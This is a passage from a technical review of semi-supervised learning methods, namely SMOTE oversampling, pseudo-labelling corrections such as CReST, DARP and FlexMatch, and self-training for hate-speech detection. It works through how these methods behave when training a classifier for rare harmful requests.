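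Balancing can also help the student detect requests that are actually harmful. When the teacher's mistakes were evenly scattered, a well-calibrated student gave harmful requests a score of 0.57, too low to pass the threshold. Balancing would raise that score to 0.995, and would raise the score of harmless requests from 0.005 to 0.42, which is still below 0.5. So oversampling the pseudo-labels helps if the teacher's false positives are spread evenly, but they are more likely to be concentrated in certain subjects, in which case oversampling hurts.

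One possible remedy is to clean the labels before using SMOTE. *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings* (2022) does this for warnings from software that checks code for faults. It groups similar examples and gives each the most common label in its group. This removes isolated false positives, but it would also relabel a harmful request as harmless if it were the only harmful one in its group.

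### Letting a model label the synthetic points

Pérez-Ortiz, Tiňo and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Synthetically Generated Data with Semi-Supervised Learning for Small and Imbalanced Datasets*, interpolated between examples as SMOTE does but left the new points unlabelled. They then trained a semi-supervised support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide empty margin on either side. If g(x) is its output and L the loss for a given label, a synthetic point contributes:

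min{ L(harmful, g(x)), L(harmless, g(x)) }

Each synthetic point therefore gets whichever label fits the current boundary better. The loss is highest for points near the boundary, so training moves the boundary into regions with few points. The first labels come from an ordinary support vector machine trained on the real examples. The algorithm then swaps pairs of labels whenever this lowers the loss, while keeping the share of positives fixed. For imbalanced data, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose that share from 50%, 70% and 90%, which allowed up to half of the synthetic points to be negative.

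They tested the idea on 27 artificial datasets and 26 real ones, none of them text. They removed 50% or 80% of one class from the real datasets to create imbalance, then ranked seven methods by G-mean. With 80% removed, their method had an average rank of 2.4, where 1 is best. Standard SMOTE averaged 4.5, and training without synthetic points averaged 7.0. An ordinary support vector machine trained on all the original data averaged 2.7.

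These ranks suggest that SMOTE's automatic labels cause harm and that a model can correct some of them. But average ranks don't show how large the differences were, and the comparison did not include a tuned threshold. The datasets were also far less imbalanced than real traffic, since a class that starts at half the data still makes up 17% of it after 80% of that class is removed.

When there are few human labels, a further problem is that SMOTE's synthetic points contain no new information about where real requests lie. If SMOTE joins a malware request to a toxin request, it fills the space between them with synthetic points, and the model then avoids drawing a boundary through that dense region. The density comes from SMOTE, so it is not evidence that requests in that region are harmful.

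Qian and Li (2020), in *Weakly Supervised-Based Oversampling for High Imbalance and High Dimensionality Data Classification*, argue that highly imbalanced data often lack the clear clusters this method needs. They instead put the SMOTE points into a similarity graph, scored them by label propagation, and kept those that scored above 0.5. Their full system, which also reduced the number of features and combined several classifiers, had the best average rank by G-mean on three real datasets, but plain SMOTE with a neural network had the best average rank by F1.

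On Qian and Li's forest-cover dataset, which has an imbalance of 100 to 1, their system raised G-mean from 0.604 to 0.719 compared with plain SMOTE, but lowered F1 from 0.079 to 0.062. Both F1 scores are very low, and harmful requests in the running example are twice as rare as the minority class in this dataset. Relabelling the synthetic points can't fix mistakes in the human labels, because the graph treats those labels as certain.

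### SemiScope: security data with few labels

The most informative experiment on the combination comes from Shu, Xia and He (2026), in *SemiScope*. They used five security datasets in which 12–20% of the items were threats:

- CIC-IDS-2017 and NSL-KDD, on network intrusions;
- UNSW-NB15, on network traffic;
- Drebin, on Android malware; and
- Phishing, on phishing attempts.

All five datasets are tables of measurements. The researchers hid 90% of the training labels, which left between about 42 and 174 labelled threats per dataset, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

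SemiScope is a program that searches for the best combination of pseudo-labelling method, acceptance threshold, SMOTE settings and classifier. It tries 100 combinations, using the results so far to choose the next one. SMOTE runs after pseudo-labelling, on the human labels and the accepted pseudo-labels together. The program applies SMOTE only if threats make up less than 30% of that data, with a target share between 20% and 50%.

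The researchers scored each method by g-measure, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of harmless items left alone, on a scale of 0 to 100. With recall r and false-positive rate f as percentages:

g = 2 × r × (100 − f) / (r + 100 − f)

| Method | CIC-IDS-2017 | Drebin | NSL-KDD | Phishing | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label propagation | 37.5 | 89.2 | 93.2 | 87.7 | 74.3 |
| Label propagation + SMOTE | 41.7 | 89.2 | 93.4 | 89.5 | 77.5 |
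| Label spreading | 37.5 | 87.1 | 93.3 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| Label spreading + SMOTE | 41.7 | 86.8 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 77.3 |
| Self-training | 46.3 | 91.0 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 85.4 |
| Self-training + tuned classifier | 58.3 | 93.0 | 97.7 | 95.5 | 90.3 |
| SemiScope | 59.0 | 93.3 | 98.0 | 96.1 | 90.6 |
| Random forest with all training labels | 62.7 | 96.7 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 92.3 |

Adding SMOTE improved the graph methods by about three to four points on CIC-IDS-2017 and UNSW-NB15. On the other three datasets, it changed the score by −0.3 to +1.8 points, less than the typical variation between seeds. Plain self-training without SMOTE beat the better SMOTE version on every dataset, by 1.8 to 7.9 points.

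Most of SemiScope's advantage over plain self-training came from tuning the classifier. When the researchers kept the default self-training settings and used all 100 trials to tune the classifier, they recovered a median of 86% of the gain. Tuning also removed the difference between pseudo-labelling methods. On CIC-IDS-2017, label propagation's score rose from 37.5 to 59.1 with a tuned classifier, slightly above the full system. On four of the five datasets, this simpler version was statistically equivalent to SemiScope to within one point, and the result for the fifth, Phishing, was inconclusive.

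This comparison also gives an indirect estimate of SMOTE's value. SMOTE, the confidence filter and the choice of pseudo-labelling method together added less than about a point on those four datasets. Shu and colleagues did not isolate SMOTE's effect on self-training, because they never removed SMOTE alone from the full system or tested default self-training with SMOTE.

Removing the confidence filter raised the average score by 0.1 points. The researchers suggest that a single threshold may not separate good pseudo-labels from bad ones because the methods' confidence scores are on different scales. SemiScope oversamples after the filter; oversampling before it would add another distortion.

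The tuned decision thresholds averaged 0.20, and 99% of them were below the default of 0.5. When a measure weights both classes equally, the best threshold for a well-calibrated classifier is roughly the share of positives in its training data. An average of 0.20 may therefore mean the search usually chose little oversampling, though tree-based classifiers are not always well calibrated.

A company with ten harmful requests could not easily repeat this tuning, because every method in the study used a fully labelled validation set 2.5 times the size of the labelled training set. For Phishing, the validation set contained about 109 threats.

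The g-measure also leaves out precision. On UNSW-NB15, SemiScope raised recall from 77.7% to 91.0% compared with plain self-training, but its false-positive rate rose from 5.1% to 9.7%. At the 0.5% prevalence of the running example, these changes would reduce precision from 7% to 4.5%.

### The 2022 predecessor

SemiScope follows an earlier system, Dapper, which Shu, Xia and colleagues (2022) tested on three datasets in *Reducing the Cost of Training Security Classifier (via Optimized Semi-Supervised Learning)*. One dataset contained 5,000 tweets, of which 4.8% were spam, described by features such as the age of the account. With 10% of the training labels, default label spreading produced a training set with only about 0.5% spam. The human-labelled spam alone would account for roughly that share, so pseudo-labelling had apparently added almost no spam, which is an extreme form of erosion.

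Dapper then used SMOTE and tuned both the pseudo-labelling and the classifier. In a test set of 1,000 tweets, 48 of them spam, default label spreading caught 14 spam tweets with one false alarm, while Dapper caught 41 with about 92 false alarms. The g-measure rose from 45 to 88, but F1 barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.45. With 90% of the training labels, Dapper lowered F1 from 0.74 to 0.47. The experiment did not separate the effect of SMOTE from that of tuning, or compare Dapper with a lower decision threshold, which might have produced a similar trade-off.

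Dapper scored 95.0 on CIC-IDS-2017, but SemiScope scored only 59.0 on a version of that dataset without duplicate records. Even a random forest with all the training labels fell from 99.0 to 62.7 without the duplicates. Duplicates that appeared in both the training and test sets had probably made the task much too easy.

### The closest test on text

No published experiment on text appears to isolate what SMOTE adds to self-training. *Addressing Limited Data for Textual Entailment Across Domains* (Shivade, Raghavan and Patwardhan, 2016) comes closest, by comparing the two methods. Its classifier searched news articles and medical records for sentences that imply a given statement, such as "She has multiple sclerosis". Only 4–6% of the labelled pairs were positive. The classifier used measures of how well the two texts matched, not embeddings.

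Adding only positive pseudo-labels in each round of self-training raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.54 on news and from 0.23 to 0.36 on medical records. On news, recall rose from 26% to 48% while precision fell from 77% to 62%. On medical records, recall rose from 15% to 39% while precision fell from 42% to 34%.

SMOTE also improved on the original classifier, but by much less than self-training when both methods added the same number of examples to the news data. This suggests that real unlabelled sentences provided information that interpolation could not. Adding only positives makes the classifier more likely to label a pair positive, so tuning the decision threshold might have achieved part of the gain. Duplicating positives until the classes were equal slightly lowered F1, but full balance may have been too large a correction at this prevalence.

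The labelled sets contained 810 positives for news and 293 for medical records, far more than the ten in the running example. Even so, the best acceptance thresholds were only 0.3 for news and 0.2 for medical records, because stricter ones admitted too few positives. By the odds formula, a news pair that scored 0.3 would have scored about 0.91 if the researchers had first fully balanced the classes. An acceptance threshold from one experiment can therefore be far too strict or far too loose in another if the teachers were trained on data with different class ratios.

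## Which changes to self-training protect the rare class?

Since 2020, researchers have proposed many ways to stop self-training from neglecting rare classes. Some change which pseudo-labels enter the training data, and others adjust the scores before the model assigns labels. Most need the class ratio of the unlabelled pool or assume one, and a wrong ratio can make the classifier worse than one trained without the pool.

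### CReST: keep every rare pseudo-label

In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) first tested FixMatch on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10. (This is a different Wei from the author of the theoretical guarantee.) The largest class had 5,000 images and the smallest had 50, an imbalance ratio of 100, and a tenth of the images had human labels. FixMatch rarely predicted the smallest class. It found only 8.4% of that class's test images, but 97.7% of the images it assigned to that class belonged there.

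CReST (class-rebalancing self-training) takes advantage of this in four steps:

1. Train FixMatch on the labelled set and the unlabelled pool.
2. Let the model predict a class for every unlabelled item.
3. Add the most confident predictions in each class to the labelled set, keeping a larger share of the rarer classes.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged set and repeat.

Number the L classes from the most common to the rarest, and let N_l be the number of labelled items in class l. The share of predictions that CReST keeps for that class is:

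μ_l = (N_(L+1−l) / N_1)^α

The formula reverses the class sizes, so rarer classes keep a larger share of their predictions. At an imbalance ratio of 100, with α at 1/3, CReST keeps every prediction for the rarest class and 22% of those for the most common class. With α at 0, it keeps every prediction, as ordinary self-training does, and accuracy did not improve over the rounds. With α at 1, it overcorrected. Between the tenth round and the last, recall on the rarest class rose from 55.0% to 71.1%, but seven of the other nine classes got much worse and overall accuracy fell by three points.

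An extended version, CReST+, adds distribution alignment, which pushes the model's average prediction towards a target class ratio. It multiplies each predicted probability q by a correction and rescales the results to add up to 1:

q_new ∝ q × (target share of the class / model's average prediction for the class)

If harmful requests make up 0.5% of the labelled set but the model's predictions for the pool average only 0.2%, a request scored at 0.60 would move up to 0.79. CReST+ also makes the target more balanced each round by raising the class shares to a power t that falls from 1 to 0.5.

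The table shows accuracy on a balanced test set, with human labels for 10% of the training images.

| Imbalance ratio | FixMatch | CReST | CReST+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.1% | 83.2% | 84.2% |
| 100 | 67.3% | 74.8% | 78.1% |
| 200 | 59.7% | 63.4% | 67.7% |

Most of the gain came from the rare classes. In one run at a ratio of 100, recall on the rarest class rose from 7.2% with FixMatch to 47.9% with CReST and 70.8% with CReST+. FixMatch found 10 of the 45 images of that class in the pool, CReST found 30 and CReST+ found 34. Recall on the most common class fell from 98.7% with FixMatch to 97.7% with CReST and 93.8% with CReST+.

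### Would the rare pseudo-labels still be precise on live traffic?

The 97.7% precision comes from a test set with 1,000 images of each class. At 8.4% recall, FixMatch correctly identified 84 images of the rarest class, so 97.7% precision means it also wrongly assigned about two of the other 9,000 images to that class. With the same error rates, a classifier would correctly label 42 of the 500 harmful requests in the running example but also label 22 harmless ones as harmful, for a precision of 66%. To stay at 97.7%, it could mislabel only one harmless request in the whole pool.

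Even 66% is a rough estimate. With only two false positives, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 94%.

CReST does not protect against low precision, because it keeps every item that the model predicts to be in the rarest class. In the earlier contamination example, the teacher labelled 698 requests harmful, of which 498 were harmless. With ten harmful and 1,990 harmless human labels, CReST would keep all 698 but only 17% of the 98,150 requests labelled harmless, so the false harmful labels would make up nearly six times as large a share of the pseudo-labels as before. CReST would probably reduce erosion, though, because it keeps only the most confident harmless labels, and the teacher is likely to be less confident about many of the 150 harmful requests it labelled harmless.

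CReST+ would add to the contamination. When t reaches 0.5, a true share of 0.5% becomes a target of:

√0.005 / (√0.005 + √0.995) = 6.6%

To meet it, the model's scores for harm would have to add up to about 6,600 across the pool, and at least 6,100 of that would fall on harmless requests. Wei and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. When they balanced too strongly in early rounds, the model mislabelled more images from common classes as rare ones, so they increased the balancing gradually.

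### Debiased pseudo-labelling

Pseudo-labels can be skewed even when the data are balanced. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four human labels per class and a balanced pool, and its pseudo-labels were still heavily skewed towards some classes. CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, also produced skewed pseudo-labels on ImageNet, a large and roughly balanced image collection. It assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times as many as the class contained.

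Wang and colleagues attribute much of the skew to classes that resemble each other. FixMatch often labelled ships as planes, for instance, and the student then learned from those labels. Their remedy keeps a running average p̂ of the model's predictions for each class and subtracts its logarithm from the raw score (logit) before assigning a pseudo-label:

corrected logit = logit − λ × log p̂

The more often the model predicts a class, the more that class's score drops, so the pseudo-labels become more balanced. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.5. They also changed the training loss to require a wider margin for classes that the model rarely predicts.

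With 40 human labels on balanced CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 94.6%, and the logit correction alone raised it to 93.3%. On the imbalanced version, with 10% of the labels, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 79.2% at an imbalance ratio of 100 and from 59.7% to 71.4% at a ratio of 200. CReST+ did slightly better (81.2% and 71.9%) when Wei and colleagues added a final correction based on the known class ratio.

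Debiased pseudo-labelling works without that ratio. When the labelled set had a ratio of 200 but the pool was balanced, it raised accuracy from 72.1% to 83.5%. CReST can't adapt when the labelled set is balanced but the pool is not, because its formula then gives every class a sampling rate of 1, which makes it ordinary self-training.

But the correction treats any skew in the predictions as bias, even when it reflects the real class balance. At a prevalence of 0.5%, even a perfect classifier's predictions are heavily skewed towards "harmless". With λ at 0.5, the correction multiplies the odds of harm by √199, or about 14. A request with a 57% real probability of harm would therefore pass an acceptance threshold of 0.95.

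This may be a reasonable compromise if the teacher is well calibrated. Take the good teacher from the previous section, which separates harmful from harmless requests by three standard deviations:

| Scores used for pseudo-labelling | Harmful labelled harmful | Harmless labelled harmful | Harmful labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 53 | 1 | 118 |
| Calibrated, then debiased (λ = 0.5) | 179 | 38 | 27 |
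| Rebalanced to 50:50 | 349 | 652 | 3 |

Debiasing more than triples the number of correct harmful labels, at a precision of 82%, and removes most of the erosion. It would make things worse with a teacher trained on rebalanced data, because it would raise harm scores that are already too high.

*Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* makes the related criticism that methods adjusting logits by an estimated class ratio treat a class that is hard to learn as if it were merely rare. Harmful requests may be both rare and hard to learn, so a single correction is unlikely to suit every kind of harm.

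### Class-specific acceptance thresholds

CReST changes how many pseudo-labels each class contributes but keeps FixMatch's acceptance threshold. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026) notes that the threshold can therefore discard rare-class predictions before rebalancing begins. An obvious alternative is to lower the threshold for classes with few confident predictions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, do this by counting the unlabelled items that the model assigns to each class with a confidence above 0.95. In the simplest version, the threshold for a class is:

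threshold = 0.95 × (count for the class / count for the largest class)

The rule treats a low count as a sign that the model hasn't learned the class well. That is reasonable only if the pool contains similar numbers of each class. An earlier method in *Building One-Shot Semi-supervised (BOSS) Learning up to Fully Supervised Performance* (Smith and Conovaloff, 2020) makes the same assumption but limits how far a threshold can fall.

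FlexMatch reduced FixMatch's error rate from 7.5% to 5.0% on balanced CIFAR-10 with 40 human labels, but raised it from 3.8% to 8.2% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SVHN's class imbalance caused the increase. The smaller classes never reached the largest class's count of confident predictions, so their thresholds stayed low throughout training and admitted wrong labels even after the model had learned those classes.

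In the running example, a perfect classifier would label 500 requests harmful and 99,500 harmless, which gives a threshold of 0.005 for harm. The model predicts "harmful" only for scores above 0.5, so every such prediction would pass. This would admit 198 correct harmful labels and 55 false ones with the good teacher's calibrated scores, and 467 correct and about 6,650 false ones with its rebalanced scores.

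Class-specific thresholds can work on imbalanced data if the method doesn't assume equal class sizes. Adsh is designed for such data and chooses each class's threshold by optimizing the number of pseudo-labels that class contributes. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies of 76.5% for Adsh, 71.5% for FixMatch and 67.7% for FlexMatch at an imbalance ratio of 100.

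### DARP: refine the pseudo-labels towards a target ratio

Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020) found in *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning* that pseudo-labelling can greatly exaggerate an imbalance. On a version of CIFAR-10 with a true imbalance ratio of 150, one method produced pseudo-labels with a ratio of 1,046.

Their method, DARP, changes the pseudo-labels as little as possible while making them add up to the right number for each class. If y_m is the original soft pseudo-label of item m, and z_m is the refined one, DARP minimizes:

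Σ w_m × KL(z_m ‖ y_m)

DARP refines the labels so that those for each class k add up to M_k, the number of items of that class in the pool. It keeps the refined labels close to the originals, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The weight w_m is larger for confident labels, so uncertain labels change most. DARP also sets a class's probability to zero for any item outside the top 2 × M_k for that class. At an imbalance ratio of 100, DARP raised FixMatch's accuracy from 71.5% to 75.5%.

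DARP depends on M_k, which a team rarely knows. If the labelled set is a random sample of the pool, its class ratio is a fair estimate. Otherwise, Kim and colleagues estimate M_k from the model's predictions and its error rates on held-out labels. For two classes, with recall r and false-positive rate f, their method amounts to:

estimated prevalence = (share of the pool flagged − f) / (r − f)

In the running example, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.445% of the pool, and the formula correctly estimates the harmful share at 0.5%. But if the team measured the false-positive rate as 0.5%, the estimate would be 1.1%, and if they measured it as 1.5%, the estimate would be negative. Even with 1,990 harmless labels, a measured rate of 1% is uncertain by nearly half a percentage point either way. Kim and colleagues also held out ten labelled items per class for the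 estimate, which would use up all the company's labelled harmful requests. Counting the harmful requests in the random sample gives a better estimate, though still a rough one.

### What happens when the ratio is wrong?

Kim and colleagues tested this with three different pools and a labelled set that had an imbalance ratio of 100. In the reversed pool, the classes with the fewest labels were the most common. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is recall averaged over all classes.

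| Method | Balanced pool | Pool with a ratio of 50 | Reversed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 58.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Distribution alignment, assuming the labelled set's ratio | 48.3% | 75.1% | 49.0% |
| Distribution alignment, estimated ratio | 85.0% | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DARP, estimated ratio | 89.7% | 77.4% | 80.1% |

Assuming a ratio of 100 when the true ratio was 50, a moderate mistake, lowered accuracy by only about two points. When the mismatch was severe, aligning to the wrong ratio was about ten points worse than ignoring the pool.

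Ordinary self-training also has trouble when the labeled and unlabeled data have different class proportions. In *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022) combined imbalanced labeled data with an unlabeled pool that made the training data balanced overall. FixMatch, a self-training method, did worse on the two classes with the fewest labels than a model trained on the human labels alone.

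For harmful requests, the most likely mismatch is that the labelled set has a much higher share of positives than live traffic. A team that matched the class balance of its pseudo-labels to a 50:50 labelled set would label 50,000 of the 100,000 requests harmful, and at least 49,500 of those labels would be false.

### A quota of 1% on a pool with 0.5% positives

Much smaller mistakes matter when the positive class is this rare. Suppose the company estimates the prevalence as 1% and labels the 1,000 highest-ranked requests harmful. The pool contains only 500 harmful requests, so at least 500 of these labels must be false and precision can't exceed 50%, however good the teacher is.

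A real teacher also ranks some harmless requests above harmful ones. The table shows what different quotas would do with a perfect ranking and with the good teacher used above.

| Quota | Requests labelled harmful | False labels, perfect ranking | False labels, good teacher | Precision, good teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.25% | 250 | 0 | 53 | 79% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 0 | 220 | 56% |
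| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 651 | 35% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,598 | 20% |

Even a quota that matches the prevalence exactly gives a precision of only 56%, because the teacher must fill it with low-confidence requests. A quota well below the estimated prevalence is safer, but only if the team leaves uncertain requests unlabelled. If the team labels every request outside a 0.25% quota as harmless, at least 250 harmful requests will be mislabelled in the training data. A team can avoid this by setting a separate quota for harmless labels and leaving the requests between the two quotas unlabelled.

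### Methods for unknown class ratios, 2025–2026

Recent work concentrates on pools whose class ratio is unknown. One approach, taken in *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025), is to estimate the ratio in a separate first step and then pass the estimate to existing methods. Doing so improved results on three image datasets, and on CIFAR-10 even inaccurate estimates did not reduce accuracy.

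Cheng and colleagues measure the model's bias instead of the pool's class ratio. They feed the network a plain black image, which contains no evidence for any class, so the network's prediction shows which classes it favours. Their method, DyTrim, leaves out more of the easiest labelled examples in those classes. It reached 84.8% on CIFAR-10 when the labelled set and the pool both had an imbalance ratio of 100. When the pool's ratio was 150 and wasn't given to the method, DyTrim reached 83.8%, compared with 69.6% for FixMatch and 72.9% for DARP.

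These experiments used about 3,700 human labels. Hou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Estimation*, used only 40, four for each class in CIFAR-10, with pools that were balanced or had imbalance ratios of up to 150. Averaged over nine such settings, four of the five methods designed for imbalanced data did worse than plain FixMatch:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SAGE (their own method) | 69.1% |
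| CGMatch, the best earlier method | 58.4% |
| CPG | 55.0% |
| FixMatch | 53.2% |
| ACR | 52.1% |
| CDMAD | 51.3% |
| Meta-Expert | 42.2% |
| SimPro | 16.3% |

CDMAD, which corrects logits with a blank image much as DyTrim does, beat FixMatch by about 13 points in Cheng and colleagues' unknown-ratio test but lost to it here. The number of labels may not be the only reason, because the two studies' labelled sets also have different class ratios. However, Hou and colleagues find that estimates of the pool's class ratio become unstable with so few labels, which leads to more wrong pseudo-labels. The company in the running example has 2,000 labels, but only ten are for harmful content, so it is closer to this experiment than to the one with 3,700 labels.

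SAGE avoids estimating the ratio. It has three main parts, and Hou and colleagues added them one at a time to measure their value over eight settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes:

- The main classifier trains only on human labels, while a temporary second classifier learns from the pseudo-labels. This raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 49.6%.
- Pseudo-labels count for less if their confidence, or their lead over the second most likely class, is below the recent average. This raised it to 55.0%.
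- A similarity graph, which follows chains of neighbours much as label propagation does, tells the model which images belong together. This raised it to 57.9%.

The first part could be especially useful for harmful requests, because false pseudo-labels can't directly change the final layer that makes the decision, though they can still affect the shared network beneath it.

Hou and colleagues warn that SAGE could fail when a class has extremely few items or overlaps heavily with others, because common-class neighbours could then dominate its graph. The running example has 199 harmless requests for every harmful one. SAGE's lead over the next-best method also varied between datasets. It was about 24 points on SVHN with an imbalanced pool whose class ratio was unknown, but averaged only 2.3 points on CIFAR-100.

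Live traffic may also contain classes that are missing from the labelled set, such as threats when a company's harmful examples include none. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) studies this mismatch with a balanced labelled set and an imbalanced pool. In a binary task, threats would still need the label "harmful", so a method couldn't simply filter them out as irrelevant.

### How the benchmarks differ from a rare binary class

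In the CIFAR-10 benchmark with an imbalance ratio of 100, the rarest class makes up 0.4% of the training images, which is close to the 0.5% of the company's requests that are harmful. But the largest class makes up only 40% of the images, whereas 99.5% of the company's requests are harmless.

The scoring differs even more, because a balanced test greatly understates how many false alarms a classifier would raise when harmful requests are rare. If CReST+ had the same effect on recall for harmless and harmful requests as it had for the most common and rarest image classes, recall on harmful requests would rise from 7.2% to 70.8%, the false-positive rate from 1.3% to 6.2%, and balanced accuracy from 53% to 82%. In the pool of 100,000, the classifier would find 318 more harmful requests and raise about 4,900 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra harmful request.

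Every correction described here also treats "harmful" as a single class, although it covers many kinds of request. A team could set the quota at exactly 0.5% and still fill much of it with malware requests, because the teacher ranks those highest, while the threats in the pool enter the training data labeled as harmless.

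## What have experiments on hate speech found?

When thousands of posts had human labels, self-training usually improved hate-speech classifiers by one to three points of F1, though some experiments found no gain or a loss. Most of the experiments report macro F1, which averages the classes' F1 scores with equal weight. Nearly all used collections in which at least 6% of the posts were hateful, and only one tested its classifier on a random stream of tweets, of which about 0.6% were hateful.

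### Starting from 200 labels

In *Unraveling the Dynamics of Semi-Supervised Hate Speech Detection*, Ludwig, Alves Pinto and colleagues (2024) used about 31,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, 36% of them hateful. They trained the teacher, a pretrained language model, with the labels of only 100 hateful and 100 normal comments. The model first learned to place comments of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart, and a linear classifier then learned to separate the two classes.

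The teacher had a macro F1 of 0.69. The best model trained on all the human labels reached 0.76, so even perfect pseudo-labels could probably have added only about seven points. The students' scores rose as the pool grew from 200 to 20,000 comments, but Ludwig and colleagues present these scores only as graphs. They used a separate labelled validation set to choose the best version of each model, so the experiment needed more than 200 labels.

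### Why did the teacher favour normal comments?

The teacher was trained on equal numbers of hateful and normal comments, but it labelled more of the pool as normal than as hateful. Its "normal" labels were also more confident and more often correct. Ludwig and colleagues note that other researchers have seen such a bias after balanced training, but they don't establish what caused it here.

The make-up of the pool explains part of the difference in label accuracy between the classes. If 36% of the comments in a pool were hateful and a teacher classified 69% of each class correctly, 80% of its normal labels would be right but only 56% of its hateful labels. Calibration may explain some of the difference in confidence. The researchers calibrated the teacher after training, and if they used the validation set, where 36% of comments were hateful, this would have pulled the average hate score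 down towards 36%. Some of the teacher's lean towards normal comments would then be justified, because those comments were more common.

Balanced labels also don't make the two classes equally easy to learn. Hateful comments take many forms, and a hundred examples may not cover them. The teacher's confidence didn't closely follow people's judgement either. The teacher was less likely to mislabel a comment as normal if people had rated it as more hateful, but hardly more likely to label it hateful with high confidence.

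### Accepting pseudo-labels by threshold or by ratio

Ludwig and colleagues compared two rules for accepting pseudo-labels. The threshold rule accepts every label with a confidence above 0.80. The ratio rule accepts the most confident 10% of the teacher's "hateful" labels and the most confident 10% of its "normal" labels. From a pool of 1,000 comments, the ratio rule always accepts about 100, while the threshold rule's number depends on the teacher's confidence.

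The researchers then built pools of 1,000 comments in which the hateful share ranged from 10% to 90%.

| As the pool's hateful share rose | Threshold rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accepted labels | Fell | Stayed the same |
| Hateful share of accepted labels | Rose | Rose from below 40% to almost 60% |
| Accuracy of accepted labels | Fell | Hardly changed |
| Student's macro F1 | Steady up to 50% hate, then fell, in some cases below the baseline | Highest near 50% hate, lower on both sides |

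No single row of the table predicts the student's score. Under the threshold rule, moving from 10% to 50% hate gave the student fewer and less accurate pseudo-labels but a better balance between the classes, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Above 50%, the better balance no longer made up for the losses. Under the ratio rule, the number and accuracy of the pseudo-labels hardly changed, so class balance, which pseudo-label accuracy doesn't measure, probably explains most of the variation in the score.

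The ratio rule can also overrepresent a rare class. Suppose a pool of 1,000 comments contains 100 hateful ones, and the teacher labels 69% of each class correctly. It labels 348 comments hateful, of which 69 are hateful and 279 are normal. The rule accepts the top 35 of these 348 and the top 65 of the rest, so 35% of the accepted comments are labeled hateful, although only 10% of the pool is hateful.

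Ludwig and colleagues recommend the threshold rule when the labelled and unlabelled posts come from the same domain, because the teacher will then label many of the unlabelled posts with high confidence. They recommend the ratio rule when the domains differ. They also suggest adding hateful posts from public or synthetic datasets to the pool, because randomly collected text contains few of them.

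### Label propagation depends on the embeddings

In *Label Propagation-Based Semi-Supervised Learning for Hate Speech Classification*, D'Sa, Illina and colleagues (2020) tested label propagation on two collections of tweets. Each had three classes (normal, abusive and hateful), and 6% of the tweets were hateful. They linked each tweet to its 80 nearest neighbours, spread the labels, and trained a small neural network on both the human and propagated labels.

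With general-purpose sentence embeddings, the network did worse than one trained on the human labels alone. The average distances between tweets in the larger collection suggest why:

| Embedding | Two normal tweets | Two hateful tweets | A normal and a hateful tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| Task-tuned, first layer | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| Task-tuned, second layer | 1.48 | 1.63 | 2.39 |

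In the general-purpose embedding, normal tweets were on average as far from each other as from hateful tweets. An average over all pairs is weak evidence about the nearest neighbours, which label propagation uses, but the drop in F1 also suggests that this embedding separates the two classes poorly.

D'Sa and colleagues made the task-tuned embeddings by training a small network on the labelled tweets and taking the activations of its two hidden layers. Label propagation with these embeddings beat the baseline when there were few labels and roughly matched it when there were many. Embeddings from the first layer sometimes did slightly better than those from the more specialized second layer.

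Task-tuned embeddings have a weakness of their own, because the network learns them from the few labels that the method is meant to extend. If it places an unfamiliar kind of threat among normal tweets, label propagation will label the threat normal. The smallest labelled sets in this experiment would have contained about 63 hateful tweets in one collection and 18 in the other, more than the ten harmful requests in the running example. The macro F1 scores don't show how much of the gain came from the hateful class.

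### Small gains, and a problem with altered text

Leite and colleagues tested self-training with five pretrained models on OLID (tweets) and ConvAbuse (conversations with chatbots). Their unlabeled pool held 365,456 tweets that contained common words such as "in" or "not". After applying an acceptance threshold of 0.80, they discarded pseudo-labels from the larger class until the two classes were equal. They also averaged the loss separately over human labels and pseudo-labels, so the pseudo-labels couldn't outweigh the human ones just because there were more of them.

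Self-training raised macro F1 for every model, by 0.6 to 1.5 points on OLID and by 0.2 to 1.1 points on ConvAbuse. The gains were similar even though the unlabeled pool consisted of tweets and ConvAbuse contains no tweets. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the balanced pseudo-labels rather than from new information about abuse. A comparison with a tuned decision threshold would have shown how much.

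The researchers then tried "noisy" self-training, which adds an altered copy of each pseudo-labelled tweet with the same label. They altered the tweets by swapping neighbouring words, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. Plain self-training did at least as well in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and back-translation was never the best method.

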